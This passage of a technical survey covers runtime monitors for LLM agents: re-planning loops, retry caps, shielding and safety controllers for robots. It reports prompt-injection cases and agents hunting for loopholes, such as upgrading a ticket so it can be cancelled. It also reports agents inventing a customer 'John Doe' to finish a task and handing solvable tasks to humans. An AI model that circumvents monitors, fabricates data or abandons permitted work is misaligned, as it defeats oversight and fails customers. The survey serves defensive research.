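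Bouchekir and colleagues entered the system, with Claude Opus 4.8 as its planner, in a competition on CAR-bench, a test for in-car assistants. The competition had 30 hidden tasks, with three tries at each.

| | With the checker | Organisers' baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Average success on a single try | 66.7% | 60.0% |
| Tasks solved in at least one of three tries | 80.0% | 66.7% |
| Tasks solved in all three tries | 53.3% | 50.0% |
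| Tokens per try | 362,000 | 82,000 |
| Time per turn | 19.2 seconds | 3.2 seconds |

The number of tasks solved on every try rose by only one. Bouchekir and colleagues explain that the planner writes a different draft each time, and that the checker can't help where no rule covers the task. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the ready-made corrections, because the system includes 25 other coded checks and a second model that reviews uncertain findings. Nineteen seconds is also a long wait for an air-conditioning request.

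Ready-made corrections suit this rule because the policy determines exactly what is missing. Sankar and colleagues' results suggest that such cases are a minority in customer service. They wrote a search that tries small changes to a refused call's arguments and returns a changed call only if it can prove that the policy allows it. Of the 1,613 refusals, only the 252 caused by argument values were candidates. The search found a permitted change for 88 of them, in a median time of 2 milliseconds. Of these changes, 64 sent a refund to the original payment method and 18 paid for a flight change by card instead of by travel certificate.

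The search ran on recorded refusals, so no agent received its corrections. In 22 cases the agent later made the same change on its own, and 16 of those tasks succeeded, compared with 7 of the other 66. The difference is encouraging, but agents that could find the correction were probably more likely to succeed anyway.

A proof that the policy allows a call also doesn't show that the customer wants it. A customer who asked for a refund to a gift card may prefer to keep the item if the money can go only to his credit card. Sankar and colleagues limit the search to changes that are meant to preserve the user's intent, and require a corrected call to pass the ordinary check again. In their system, a customer's confirmation applies only to the exact arguments he agreed to, so the planner would have to ask him again before making the corrected refund.

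## Running the re-planning loop and knowing when to stop

Every new proposal goes back through the monitor, so a refusal starts a loop. Solko-Breslin and colleagues describe one pass through it as an "intercept-evaluate-commit cycle". With a limit on refusals added, the loop is:

```
refusals ← 0
repeat
    a  ← the planner's next proposed action
    s′ ← Δ(s, a)                      predict the next state
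    if the policy allows s′:
        execute a, update s, add the result to the context
    else:
        discard s′, add the violation message to the context
        refusals ← refusals + 1
until the planner gives a final answer or refusals = limit
```

Here s is the current state, including the record of the run if any rule needs it, and Δ is a function that predicts the state after the action. Refusing an action discards only the prediction, so there is nothing to undo in the real system.

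Suppose the airline sets the limit at three, and the planner proposes cancelling a ticket the customer bought 13 days ago. The monitor predicts how the database would look after the cancellation, with an old, uninsured ticket in the cheapest fare class marked as cancelled. The policy forbids this, so the monitor discards the prediction and returns its reasons to the planner. The planner tells the customer that the ticket is not eligible for cancellation, and the loop ends correctly after one refusal.

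If the customer argues and the planner proposes the cancellation again with a new reason, the monitor refuses again, because no reason makes an uninsured ticket eligible. After a third refusal, the harness stops requesting new plans and sends a fixed reply. The harness has to count refusals across the whole conversation, or a persistent customer could get the planner three new tries with every message.

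The loop is safe to repeat only because a refused action has no effect. An allowed call that times out, such as a refund, may already have gone through. Sankar and colleagues therefore record each allowed call before the tool runs. If the outcome is unknown, the system keeps the record and doesn't retry the call automatically, so the customer can't receive the same refund twice.

### Three ways to get a new proposal

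The simplest way to re-plan is to add the violation message to the planner's context and query the model again. This works with any model, but the planner has to find an alternative itself, and weak planners often repeat the refused call. When Sankar and colleagues' monitor returned only a bare denial, a model with 2 billion parameters made 271 blocked calls for 141 distinct actions, or about 1.9 per action. When the monitor returned the broken rule and a hint, the model made 1.4 per action.

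Agent-C, the solver-based system by Kamath and colleagues, can intervene while the model is still writing the call. It works in five steps:

1. Parse the model's partial output into a proposed tool call.
2. Look up any current data that the rules refer to.
3. Check whether adding the call to the record of the run would break a rule.
4. If it would, sample again from the model, with a penalty on the output that caused the violation.
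5. Continue until the model produces a compliant call or the retry limit runs out.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token. If the model's most likely tool call is forbidden, a less likely one may be allowed. Agent-C uses a grammar that divides a tool call into a name and arguments, so it can back up by exactly one part. If an argument has the wrong type, Agent-C discards only that argument. If the finished call breaks a rule, it goes back to the tool name. For example, a shop agent that starts to look up an order before identifying the customer can switch to the identification tool without processing the whole prompt again.

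This requires access to the token probabilities, which companies that sell closed models generally don't provide in full. For those models, Agent-C uses a coarser version that waits for a complete call, checks it, and resends the entire prompt if the call breaks a rule. When either version runs out of retries, Agent-C inserts a call to a harmless tool that records the possible reasons for the failure. This puts an error message in the planner's context, as in the simplest method.

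Regeneration can fix a call without correcting the mistake that led to it. If the plan relies on the false assumption that the customer bought his ticket this morning, discarding the cancellation call doesn't correct that assumption, and the next most likely call may be no better. Regeneration probably works best when the error is in the call itself, such as a missing earlier step or a wrong argument.

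The remaining method gives the planner a route. In Soteria, He and colleagues present the verified plan as a "worklist", a flowchart of the remaining steps that gets shorter as results arrive. Their example is a reservation made 12 hours ago, which the agent may cancel once it has checked that the customer hasn't flown any part of the trip:

| Planner's call | Result |
|---|---|
| Look up the reservation | Allowed |
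| Cancel it | Refused, because the flown check is missing |
| Check whether any flight has been flown | Allowed; none has |
| Calculate the hours since booking | Allowed; 12 hours |
| Cancel the reservation | Allowed |

Soteria can use the plan in two ways. In strict mode, the system refuses any call that the plan doesn't permit at the current stage and lists the permitted calls. This also blocks harmless requests, such as looking up a second reservation that the customer asks about just before the cancellation. In the usual mode, the planner may leave the plan, and the monitor refuses only calls that break a rule. If the worklist offers no other branch after a refusal, the planner has to work out the next step from the reason for the refusal.

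On airline tasks, Soteria's model costs were 1.7 to 6.7 times those of the same agents without a guardrail, mainly because Soteria makes a new plan at every turn of the conversation. On single-request tasks, where it plans only once, it usually cost less than the unguarded agent.

### External critics since 2024

Researchers were pairing language models with external checkers before most of these monitors existed. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati and colleagues, 2024) proposed having a model suggest plans and external critics check them. *Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework* (2024) applied this to travel planning, with a loop that ran until every critic accepted the plan or ten iterations had passed. If the critics are correct, any plan they accept is valid, but the model may never produce one. These critics checked plans before any action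 was taken, whereas an agent's monitor often blocks an action after earlier ones have taken effect.

*Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024) distinguishes prompts that add knowledge about the problem from prompts that merely urge the model to try again. Agarwal and Jain (2026), in *FIRE*, tested this difference on command-line tasks. They wrote rules that recognise a situation in which agents had previously failed, such as starting a server that will shut down when the agent's session ends. Most of the rules give an instruction, and two refuse an action. The researchers then ran a mid-priced OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Terra, twice on each of 14 relevant tasks under five conditions:

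| Intervention | Attempts passed (of 28) |
|---|---|
| None | 11 |
| The specific rules | 17 |
| Generic advice at the same moments | 10 |
| A standing instruction to verify the work | 11 |
| A request to reconsider | 12 |

Interrupting the agent at the right moment had no effect by itself, so the improvement probably came from the content of the rules. But the sample is small, and the specific rules beat the generic advice by 25 percentage points with a 95% confidence interval from 7 to 46 (p = 0.061). Agarwal and Jain also work for Failproof AI, which probably has an interest in the result.

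Other evidence suggests why a second plan often fails like the first. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 34 runs the system responded to a problem, usually by retrying or re-planning. None of these responses fully removed the error from the agents' working state, and only four removed part of it. Typically the new plan changed the next action but still relied on the same mistaken belief, so the agents went back into the same loop in another form. The sample included only failed runs, so it doesn't show how often re-planning works, but it does support including the facts in a violation message.

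### What another try is worth

If each try has an independent probability p of success, the chance that at least one of n tries succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 0.3, three tries give 1 − 0.7³ = 0.657, or 65.7%. But if a planner that fails once is likely to fail again for the same reason, the total grows much more slowly. The middle column below assumes that the chance drops to 5% after the first failure:

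| Tries | Independent, 30% each | 30% at first, then 5% | Failures always repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| 2 | 51.0% | 33.5% | 30.0% |
| 3 | 65.7% | 36.8% | 30.0% |
| 5 | 83.2% | 43.0% | 30.0% |
| 10 | 97.2% | 55.9% | 30.0% |

He and colleagues' results on plan verification show that retries can be far from independent. When GPT-5.4-mini wrote each airline plan from scratch, 23.3% of plans passed the verifier on the first attempt. Eight independent tries at that rate would pass about 88% of plans, but only 38 of 60 (63%) passed within the budget of eight retries, even though the model received the verifier's diagnosis each time. Most of the plans that kept failing broke a policy rule and needed a new design.

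With a library of ready-made sub-plans, 48.5% of the 68 requests passed on the first attempt and 65 (96%) passed within the budget. Most of the remaining errors were in the plan's syntax, which a model can fix one at a time. Some requests were also harder than others, which would produce a shortfall even if the tries on each request were independent. Either way, another try is least likely to help on requests that have already failed several times.

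The retry limit doesn't always have to be very low. With up to eight planning retries, Soteria completed 60% of airline tasks in a single run. With three, it averaged 50.8% over five runs. Some of the gap may be due to chance, since the higher figure comes from only one run. Planning retries also change nothing outside the system, so they take only time and money.

### When to stop

With a coded monitor, repeating a refused call is pointless unless something has changed. If the customer has confirmed the booking since the refusal, for example, the same call may now be allowed. *RegenHarness* (2026), a robot control system, records each failure with its evidence so it can forbid repeating the same action without new evidence. *ToolMATH* (2026), a tool-use benchmark, is more lenient with duplicates. It returns the stored result of an identical call with a reminder, and after several repeats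 it ignores the call and instructs the model to move on.

A ban on duplicates doesn't catch a planner that keeps changing its call without making progress, so the loop also needs a limit on the number of attempts. In *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer's screen, the agent gets at most three proposals at any state. If the checker rejects all three, the run ends and counts as a failure. *RegenHarness* limits attempts for each action and for the whole task. Without the task-wide limit, an agent could use up its tries on one action after another and never finish.

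An attacker may also want the loop to continue forever. *Kaer* (Mallick, Rose and colleagues, 2026) considers a system in which a central planner assigns work to several agents, one of which is malicious and reports failures in order to trigger re-planning. Kaer limits how many failures per task can lead to a new plan and ends the task after a fixed number of consecutive rejected plans. If a user refuses to authorise a proposed change, the planner can't propose it again for the same failure.

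Kaer also restricts what an agent can report when it fails. The planner receives one or more of 13 fixed failure conditions, such as "information not found", but none of the agent's own text, which could contain planted instructions. The planner can change the plan only through seven operations, and the new plan must satisfy the same policies as the old one. In the researchers' tests with GPT-5.6 Sol, Kaer blocked 92.3% of attacks, compared with 35.0% for an undefended system. Violation messages for a single agent could likewise leave out any text that an outsider wrote.

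Counting refusals can't detect an agent that is stuck but proposes nothing forbidden. Wang et al. describe an agent that sent a question to the wrong colleague and then spent 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. They judged that a rule for detecting stalled runs would have applied to 40% of their failed runs, but they didn't test whether it would have made those runs succeed.

The designer must also decide what happens when the checker itself fails. Reddy and colleagues' gate allows the call if a check crashes. Sankar and colleagues refuse the call, and they distinguish an error from a false condition, so a missing record can't satisfy a rule such as "allow the refund if the order is not already refunded". *AgentRewind* (2026), which uses a second model as its monitor, also blocks an action if the monitor's reply is unreadable.

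When a check fails to complete, refusing is the better default for actions that are hard to reverse. But the system should report this to the planner, because changing the action won't fix the checker. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, Codex reports timeouts separately from denials and tells the agent that a timeout alone doesn't prove the action unsafe.

When the limit is reached, the system can let the action through, end the task or hand it to a person. JevAct, the hybrid checker for airline agents, lets the action through after two objections, which gives up the guarantee. Handing the task to a person keeps the guarantee if that person has the authority to make an exception, but the agent shouldn't hand over tasks it could complete itself. In the tau2-bench shop, Claude Opus 4.6 without a guardrail made the required change in only 57% of the tasks that needed one, and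 in 23 tasks it transferred the customer to a human instead. In one of those 23, it had already found the customer, the order and the replacement product.

### What deployed coding agents do

Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code both use a model to check risky actions, and both limit how long an agent can go on after refusals. Codex's Auto-review examines actions that would go beyond the sandbox. When it denies one, it returns its reason and tells the agent not to attempt a workaround (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex CLI Auto-Review Internals*). The agent may continue only with what OpenAI calls a "materially safer alternative". Otherwise, it must stop and ask the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* similarly reports that Claude usually finds a safer way or asks for permission.

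| | Codex Auto-review | Claude Code auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on refusals in a row | 3 | 3 |
| Limit on total refusals | 10 in the last 50 reviews of a turn | 20 in a session |
| At the limit | Aborts the turn with a warning | Returns to manual approval |

An approved action resets Codex's count of consecutive refusals, so without the limit on total refusals, an agent that mixes refused actions with harmless ones could continue indefinitely.

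In OpenAI's own use, Auto-review approves about 99% of the actions it examines. If refusals were independent, the probability of three in a row would be about one in a million, so three in a row nearly always means that the agent is stuck or the reviewer keeps making the same mistake. In case the reviewer is wrong, Codex lets the user approve a recently denied action for one retry.

Codex and Claude Code both block some actions without a decision from the reviewer. *When Guardian Approval Goes Wrong* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that Codex denies an action if its reviewer finishes without deciding. Claude Code checks the user's "deny" rules before it runs its classifier (Anthropic, *Configure auto mode*), and these rules block actions in every mode, including the one that skips permission prompts (Anthropic, *permission modes*). Because no model's judgment can override them, they are the closest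 thing in either product's documentation to a rule in Anderson's sense.

### When re-planning becomes a search for a loophole

The main objection to re-planning is that it can turn into a search for an action that satisfies the wording of a rule but defeats its purpose. The loop continues until the monitor accepts something, and each refusal gives the planner more information about what the monitor will accept. Retries help a planner with a legitimate goal find an allowed action, but they also give a planner with a forbidden goal more chances to get past the monitor. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of getting past, the chance that at least one does is 14% after three attempts and 64% after twenty.

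A planner can do this without bad intentions. Claw Times quotes OpenAI's explanation that an agent trained to complete tasks is under pressure to treat an approval boundary as "just another obstacle to overcome".

In an example He and colleagues give from the airline benchmark, a customer asked GPT-5.4-mini, running without a guardrail, to cancel two reservations. The agent upgraded one to business class, which the policy lets customers cancel, and then cancelled it. The researchers call this a workaround that the policy doesn't permit. Their monitor would have blocked the cancellation until the agent checked that no flight had been flown. But their written rule allows any business-class booking to be cancelled, so the monitor would apparently have allowed this one after that check and a fresh lookup of the upgraded reservation.

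The example is less clear-cut than it looks. The run received full marks on the benchmark, so the expected solution presumably includes the upgrade. An airline might be happy to sell a customer an expensive upgrade and then let him cancel, or it might consider this an abuse of the rule. The policy's owner has to decide, because neither the monitor nor the planner can.

One reply to the objection is to write rules about effects, as in ARGUS, which blocks other ways of reaching the same forbidden result. This doesn't help with the upgrade, because the policy allows the final effect, a cancelled business-class ticket. To prevent that, the airline needs a rule about the booking's history, such as a ban on cancelling a ticket that the agent upgraded in the same conversation. A monitor can easily enforce such a rule, but someone has to anticipate the need for it.

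A cap on refusals can stop a planner that needs many attempts to find a loophole, even one nobody anticipated. It works better if the monitor counts all refused actions that serve the same goal, whichever tools the planner used. But it does nothing against a planner that finds a loophole on its first try. The agent that upgraded the ticket had the policy in its prompt and was never refused.

The planner can also follow a norm against working around rules. Under Microsoft's September 2026 draft code of conduct for its models, a model should fail a task before working around a rule. Codex's instruction after a denial applies the same idea to a single refusal. Of the three replies, only this one can cover a loophole nobody foresaw on the first attempt, but it depends on the planner's judgment and compliance, which a monitor is supposed to make unnecessary. Claw Times reports that in OpenAI's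 internal use, Codex found a safer alternative after more than half of its rejections without involving the user. That is encouraging, but the figure alone doesn't show how many of those alternatives respected the purpose of the refusal.

A monitor can enforce part of this norm. After refusing to cancel a booking, it could require a person's approval for any further change to that booking in the same conversation. This would stop an upgrade that the planner proposes only after the refusal, but it would also delay some customers who really want a better seat.

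## Monitors between a planner and a physical machine

When the airline's monitor blocks a cancellation, the booking stays as it was, so the delay does no harm while the planner looks for another action. A moving machine, however, keeps moving during that time. If a monitor blocks a steering command, the car stays on its current course, perhaps towards a cliff.

There is also less time to check and re-plan. The in-car assistant that re-planned its air-conditioning calls took 19 seconds a turn, and a car at motorway speed covers more than half a kilometre in that time. Many physical effects, such as a collision, are permanent, whereas an airline can usually reinstate a booking. A machine's monitor also often has to estimate the machine's state from sensors that may be noisy, broken or under attack, while the airline's monitor looks up a purchase date.

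Control engineers worked on these problems long before language models existed. Their main solution was to ensure that the system always has a safe alternative to any action it rejects.

### A simple controller in reserve

*A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes the Simplex architecture, which lets engineers replace the software of a running plant even if the new software has errors. In one of the paper's stories, a line manager turns down a proven process improvement because the last change to the control code had stopped production. Running several copies of the controller and taking a majority vote doesn't make such changes safe. An upgraded copy is outvoted until engineers have upgraded most of the copies, and then a bug in the new software can control the system.

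Simplex instead pairs the complex controller with a simple, verified one. In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha (2008) explains the idea with a sorting example. A fast, unverified program sorts a list, and a small trusted program checks that the result is in order. If the check fails or the fast program takes too long, a slow but verified program sorts the list, so the output is always correct even if the fast program is faulty.

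A command to an aircraft is harder to check, because often nobody can determine in advance whether it is the right one. Simplex makes the check easier by testing only whether the machine would still be in a state that the simple controller can handle. If a command might take the machine outside that region, the system rejects it and the simple controller can take over. Otherwise the system accepts the complex controller's command without establishing that it is the right one. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has a new and sophisticated normal flight controller and a backup that uses control laws from the 747, proven over more than 25 years of service. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range the backup can handle.

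The system therefore has to act before anything goes wrong. Sha and colleagues call the distance between normal operation and the nearest accident the safety margin, like a walker's distance from a cliff edge. A monitor that detects the violation only after the walker has gone over the edge is correct, but too late for any controller to fix it.

For the guarantee to hold, Sha requires that faults in the complex software not corrupt the simple controller or the switching software, which is close to Anderson's demand for tamper-proofing. The simple controller must also run on time, a requirement absent from Anderson's list, and work despite the faults the designers planned for. Crenshaw (2008) describes Simplex as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. This works only if a simple, safe controller exists. An aircraft has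 one, but it is less obvious what it would be for a household robot carrying a pan of hot oil.

### Keeping a safe action available

Shielding computes the safe alternatives instead of relying on engineers to build a backup controller. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues developed it in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. Their shield needs a rough model of how the environment can respond and a safety rule written in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what must always or eventually hold.

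One of their examples is a 100-litre water tank with a valve. While the valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in per second. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out per second whether the valve is open or closed. The tank must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve must also stay in each new position for at least three seconds.

Suppose a monitor checks only whether an action would break a rule within the next second. It lets the controller open the valve at 96 litres, because the tank will hold at most 98 a second later. If the tank does reach 98 litres, leaving the valve open could fill it to 100, and closing the valve would break the three-second rule. Refusing both actions doesn't help, because the valve must be either open or closed.

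The shield avoids this by working out the worst case in advance:

highest level at which the valve may open: 93 litres, since 93 + 3 × 2 = 99

lowest level at which the valve may close: 4 litres, since 4 − 3 × 1 = 1

To find such limits automatically, Alshiekh and colleagues treat control as a game. At each turn the environment chooses what the sensors report, anything the model permits, and then the controller chooses an action. The controller wins if it never enters an unsafe state. The shield needs the set W of states from which the controller can always win. W is the largest set of safe states such that

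for every state g in W and every observation l, there is an action a with δ(g, l, a) in W,

where δ gives the next state. An algorithm can start with all the safe states, remove any from which the environment can force the controller out of the set, and repeat until nothing changes. The tank's game has 602 states.

The shield permits an action only if it leads to a state in W. By the definition of W, every such state has at least one permitted action, so the controller always has a safe action as long as it starts in W. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield blocks an action only if some environment consistent with the model could then lead to a violation.

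Agent-C needs only one continuation that satisfies the rules, so it can let an agent cancel a flight and then fail to book the next one. A shield would block the cancellation if its model included failed payments and its rules forbade leaving the customer without a flight, because it requires the controller to have a safe response to everything the environment might do.

A shield placed before the learner supplies a list of safe actions to choose from. It can instead be placed after the learner, where it replaces an unsafe choice, for example with a right turn, as in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024). The replacement is safe but may be useless for the task, so Alshiekh and colleagues suggest that the learner rank several actions and the shield take the first safe one. A language-model planner could also rank its actions, which would avoid a round of re-planning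 when time is short.

The guarantee depends on the model of the environment. If the tank's valve can actually let in 3 litres a second, opening it at 93 litres could overflow the tank. It is easy to write down everything a tank can do, but much harder for a kitchen or a busy road.

### Violation messages for robots

*Plug in the Safety Chip* (Yang, Raman and colleagues, 2023), from Brown University, describes a monitor for robots whose planner is a language model. GPT-4 translates constraints such as "never pick up phone" from English into temporal logic. An expert checks each formula, and software converts all the formulas into an automaton that tracks the robot's progress.

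In one example, the robot has to reach the toilet, but it must enter the living room before the bathroom, and the bedroom before the living room. The planner proposes walking to the bathroom. The monitor rejects this, and an error message names the constraint that the robot would break. The planner then proposes the living room, which is also rejected, and then plans a route through the bedroom. The automaton alone determines whether an action is allowed, and GPT-4 only writes the explanation. Yang and colleagues added explanations because a planner whose action is blocked without one tends to propose something similar.

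The evaluation used VirtualHome, a household simulator, with 20 tasks and one to five constraints per task. The safety rate is the share of runs in which the agent broke no constraint.

| Agent | Navigation: success | Navigation: safety | Handling objects: success | Handling objects: safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraints given | 90% | 38% | 94% | 30% |
| Expert-written constraints in the prompt | 100% | 54% | 96% | 62% |
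| Safety chip, translations unchecked | 76% | 84% | 88% | 94% |
| Safety chip, translations checked by experts | 98% | 100% | 98% | 100% |

Mistranslated rules lowered both safety and success, as they did for the airline. On a real Spot robot with up to ten constraints, the checked version again reached 98% success and 100% safety. Putting the constraints in the prompt gave the same success rate but only 34% safety, and 0% safety with more than five constraints. In three further tests, the task contradicted the constraints. The safety chip aborted each time, while the unmonitored planners continued and broke the rules.

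These were easy conditions for a monitor. Each simulated task came with an example sequence of actions that would be correct without the constraints. Yang and colleagues also assumed that the monitor always had accurate information about every object's state and that nothing failed mechanically. The actions were steps such as "walk to bedroom", and the robot could presumably stand still between them while waiting for GPT-4. Refusing an action works well for such a robot because it can stand still instead.

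### Watching an action after it starts

A tool call in a booking system finishes almost at once, but a robot may take a minute to fetch a cup, and somebody can walk into its path after the monitor has approved the action. The system in *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) therefore keeps checking while the robot moves. Before an action starts, the system can allow it, deny it, modify it or refer it to a person. If a robot is about to grasp an object near people, for example, the system can reduce the force and speed without asking the planner for a new proposal. A "watcher" then tracks the sensor readings and can pause the action, and a recovery component decides whether to retry, return to a safe position or hand over control.

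Qin and colleagues compared this system with direct execution and with their own reimplementations of two published designs that check only before execution. They ran 1,000 simulated trials per method.

| | No checks | Checks before execution only | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised actions intercepted | 0% | 96.2% | 96.2% |
| Violations detected during execution | 0% | 0% | 61.3% |
| Violations after which the robot continued unsafely | 100% | 100% | 22.2% |
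| Successful recoveries from failure | 33.4% | 32.0–38.3% | 90.7% |

The researchers chose the detection rate, so it doesn't show how good a real detector would be. They set the watcher's probability of detecting a violation at 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, depending on the environment, for an average of 0.6. When they varied the setting from 0 to 1, detection rose from 0% to 96.4%. The experiment does show how the rest of the system responds to a detector of a given quality. The watcher caught only 24.8% of cases where a person came too close, mainly because it checked for people in just one of the four environments.

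Returning a robot to an earlier safe state is also harder than restoring a database. The system did it in only 53.3% of attempts, partly because some actions can't be reversed.

Qin and colleagues' system halts everything if the monitor crashes. They acknowledge that this could cause failures when time is critical, and it would be a poor default for a drone in the air. They also don't recommend their system for control loops that run faster than once a millisecond, where safety has to come from the low-level controller or the hardware. It is probably sensible to have a fast, simple controller keep the machine safe while a slower monitor and the planner work out what to do next.

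### Refusals in a simulated evacuation

Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues tested the full re-planning loop on a simulated agent that organises medical evacuations (*Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, 2026). The agent chooses landing sites, requests clearances and sends casualty records to hospitals, while others carry out its requests.

Before allowing a call, the monitor (called a shield) applies it to a copy of the simulated world and checks the result against rules about place, time and content. For example, a landing site must be at least 4 km from a threat unless terrain hides it, so an exposed site 3 km away fails but one 2.5 km away behind hills passes. The monitor also needs a record of earlier steps. An aircraft may carry a protective medical marking, transport ammunition or cross the front line, but not all three at once. A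 simpler monitor that checked each call without this record missed six of nine such attacks and refused a third of the legitimate runs.

One experiment used Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, as the planner. The monitor returned its refusals to the model so that the model could re-plan. Half the runs contained an injected instruction to take a prohibited action.

| | Reached the prohibited state, no monitor | Reached it with the monitor | Refusals per monitored run |
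|---|---|---|---|
| Injected instructions | 6 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 2.4 |
| No injected instructions | 1 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 4.6 |

With so few runs, the 95% interval is 25% to 75% for six in twelve and 0% to 24% for zero in twelve. Without injected instructions, 11 of the 12 unmonitored runs never reached the prohibited state, yet the monitor intervened nearly twice as often in this condition as it did under attack (last column). The model could re-plan after a refusal and still complete the task, but each refusal uses time that a casualty may not have.

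A second experiment measured recovery from refusals, using a scripted planner in place of the model. The script contains no rules about sharing records and first picks the fastest hospital. After a refusal, it reads the reason, then tries another hospital or requests the missing authorisation. Without the monitor, it delivered the record in all 400 runs but broke a rule in 77.0% of them. With the monitor, it broke no rules and delivered the record in 85.0% of runs.

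The monitor refused at least one action in 308 runs, and 248 of these (80.5%) still ended in a permitted delivery. In the other 60, no permitted hospital was reachable. The script therefore recovered whenever it could, and the 80.5% mostly reflects how often the researchers made the task impossible. A language model would probably do worse, because it can misread a refusal. Enforcement added a median of two tool calls and one round of planning.

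Kekatos and colleagues also looked for gaps in their monitor and found two. Three tools could store or copy a record without passing the location check, and the agent could issue itself an authorisation that was supposed to come from someone else. They fixed both problems and added a test to confirm that every tool that can place a record goes through the check.

### When the facts come from sensors

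The evacuation monitor had exact knowledge of its simulated world. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *ConfGuard*, consider an agent whose most important fact is an estimate. It schedules maintenance for aircraft engines, and a separate trained model uses sensor readings to predict how many more cycles each engine can run. The researchers put an interval of 27.9 cycles on either side of each prediction, which should contain the true value at least 90% of the time on ordinary data. A fixed rule turns the interval into a decision:

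- If the whole interval is below 25 cycles, maintain the engine now.
- If the whole interval is above 60 cycles, do nothing.
- Otherwise, inspect the engine.

Suppose the predicted remaining life is 70 cycles, so the interval runs from 42.1 to 97.9. The agent looks up the maintenance procedure and finds a document where an attacker has planted an instruction to replace the unit immediately. The agent follows the instruction and requests immediate maintenance, but accurately reports the remaining life as 70 cycles.

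ConfGuard checks the decision and refuses this request. The rule calls for immediate maintenance only if the upper end of the range is below 25, and lets the agent do nothing only if the lower end is above 60. The range here is 42.1 to 97.9, so the right decision is an inspection. A monitor that checks only the reported value would pass the request, because 70 lies in that range. After a refusal, the planner gets one more try, and if that fails too, a person decides.

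The planted document can't affect the interval, which depends only on the sensor readings. But an attacker who can alter those readings can move the interval, and the rule would then require the wrong decision. ConfGuard therefore checks each prediction against the engine's recent history before the planner runs. Remaining life can't go up, and it falls by at most one cycle per cycle of use. An engine with 70 cycles left should have about 60 after ten more, so a sudden prediction of 5 suggests a problem with the readings, and ConfGuard refers the case to a person.

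Arunkumar and colleagues tested the two checks with Qwen3-14B, an open model, as the planner:

| | Planted text succeeds | Altered sensors succeed | Normal decisions sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision rule in the prompt only | 29% | 54% | – |
| History check only | 26% | 8% | 8% |
| Decision check only | 0% | 88% | 0% |
| Both checks | 0% | 12% | 8% |
| Both checks, no second try | 0% | 8% | 46% |

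With only the decision check, attacks on the sensors succeeded more often than with no monitor. The false readings indicated that immediate maintenance was needed, but in 102 of 300 cases the planner had cautiously asked for an inspection, which would have done no harm. The monitor rejected the inspection, and the planner then requested the maintenance. ActPlane's explanations likewise made agents more likely to follow mistaken rules.

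The second try helps a lot in normal operation, where the planner disagreed with the rule 41% of the time. After a refusal, the planner switched to the required urgency in all 951 cases. In effect, the rule sets the urgency and the planner chooses the rest of the work order, such as the parts and the technician. Arunkumar and colleagues point out that the 0% success rate for planted text follows from this design, because the monitor refuses any urgency that differs from the rule's. Planted text that changed other fields, such as the part number, still succeeded in 16% of cases with both checks. Adding a monitor that tracks where each argument came from reduced this to zero.

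The history check is vulnerable to gradual tampering because each reading it accepts becomes part of the history used to check the next one. In a simulation, an idealised attacker who knew the thresholds and altered the readings gradually could still trigger false alarms on 64% of readings from healthy engines. Making the check more sensitive slows the attack but doesn't stop it. Stopping it would require a reference that the attacker can't influence.

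## The argument that a monitor improves compliance without reducing capability

ConfGuard's response to false sensor readings showed that a monitor can also do harm. The claim that a monitor can improve an agent's worst behaviour without limiting its best work therefore needs an argument.

### The floor and the peak

The floor is how badly an agent can violate its policy. The average measure is the share of tasks with at least one violation, and the worst-case measure is the most harmful violation that can take effect in any run. Either measure can change without the other. For example, a monitor that stops a thousand small baggage errors but misses a leak of the customer database improves the average but not the worst case.

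Both measures count only violations that take effect. Operators should also count attempts, because they show what would happen if the monitor failed. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026), for example, Llama 3.1 attempted violations at a rate of 82% in one condition, but only 41% took effect.

The peak is the best result the agent can achieve, and its meaning depends on whether unsafe successes count. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, describe a retail task in which a customer was reluctant to share identifying details. The agent made up a customer called John Doe with the zip code 12345, the lookup tool accepted this, and the run received full marks. To separate such runs from proper ones, the researchers give each task a reward of 1 if the agent completed it and a violation score of 1 if the agent broke at least one rule.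 Over n tasks,

success rate = (1/n) Σ rewardᵢ

safe success rate = (1/n) Σ rewardᵢ × (1 − violationᵢ)

unsafe success rate = success rate − safe success rate.

If unsafe successes count towards an agent's peak performance, the claim that a monitor doesn't reduce capability is false whenever breaking a rule is the best way to finish a task. For example, an agent that skips identity checks can help customers who have forgotten their details, and a monitor would prevent that. The claim is defensible only if the peak means the best result among runs that obey the policy, so we use that definition from here on. The claim can still be false under this definition, because a monitor can also block runs that obey the policy.

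### Five premises

The argument needs five premises:

1. Every action with consequences passes through the monitor before it takes effect.
2. The rules cover the violations that matter.
3. A run that obeys the policy passes through the monitor unchanged.
4. After a refusal, the planner can find a permitted route to the goal if one exists.
5. Checking costs little time and money.

The conclusion follows in two steps. Let C be the set of runs that obey the policy, M the set of runs that can take effect with the monitor in place, and u(r) the value of run r. The first two premises keep violations out, so M ⊆ C. The third keeps every compliant run available, so C ⊆ M. Therefore M = C, and

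max u(r) over M = max u(r) over C.

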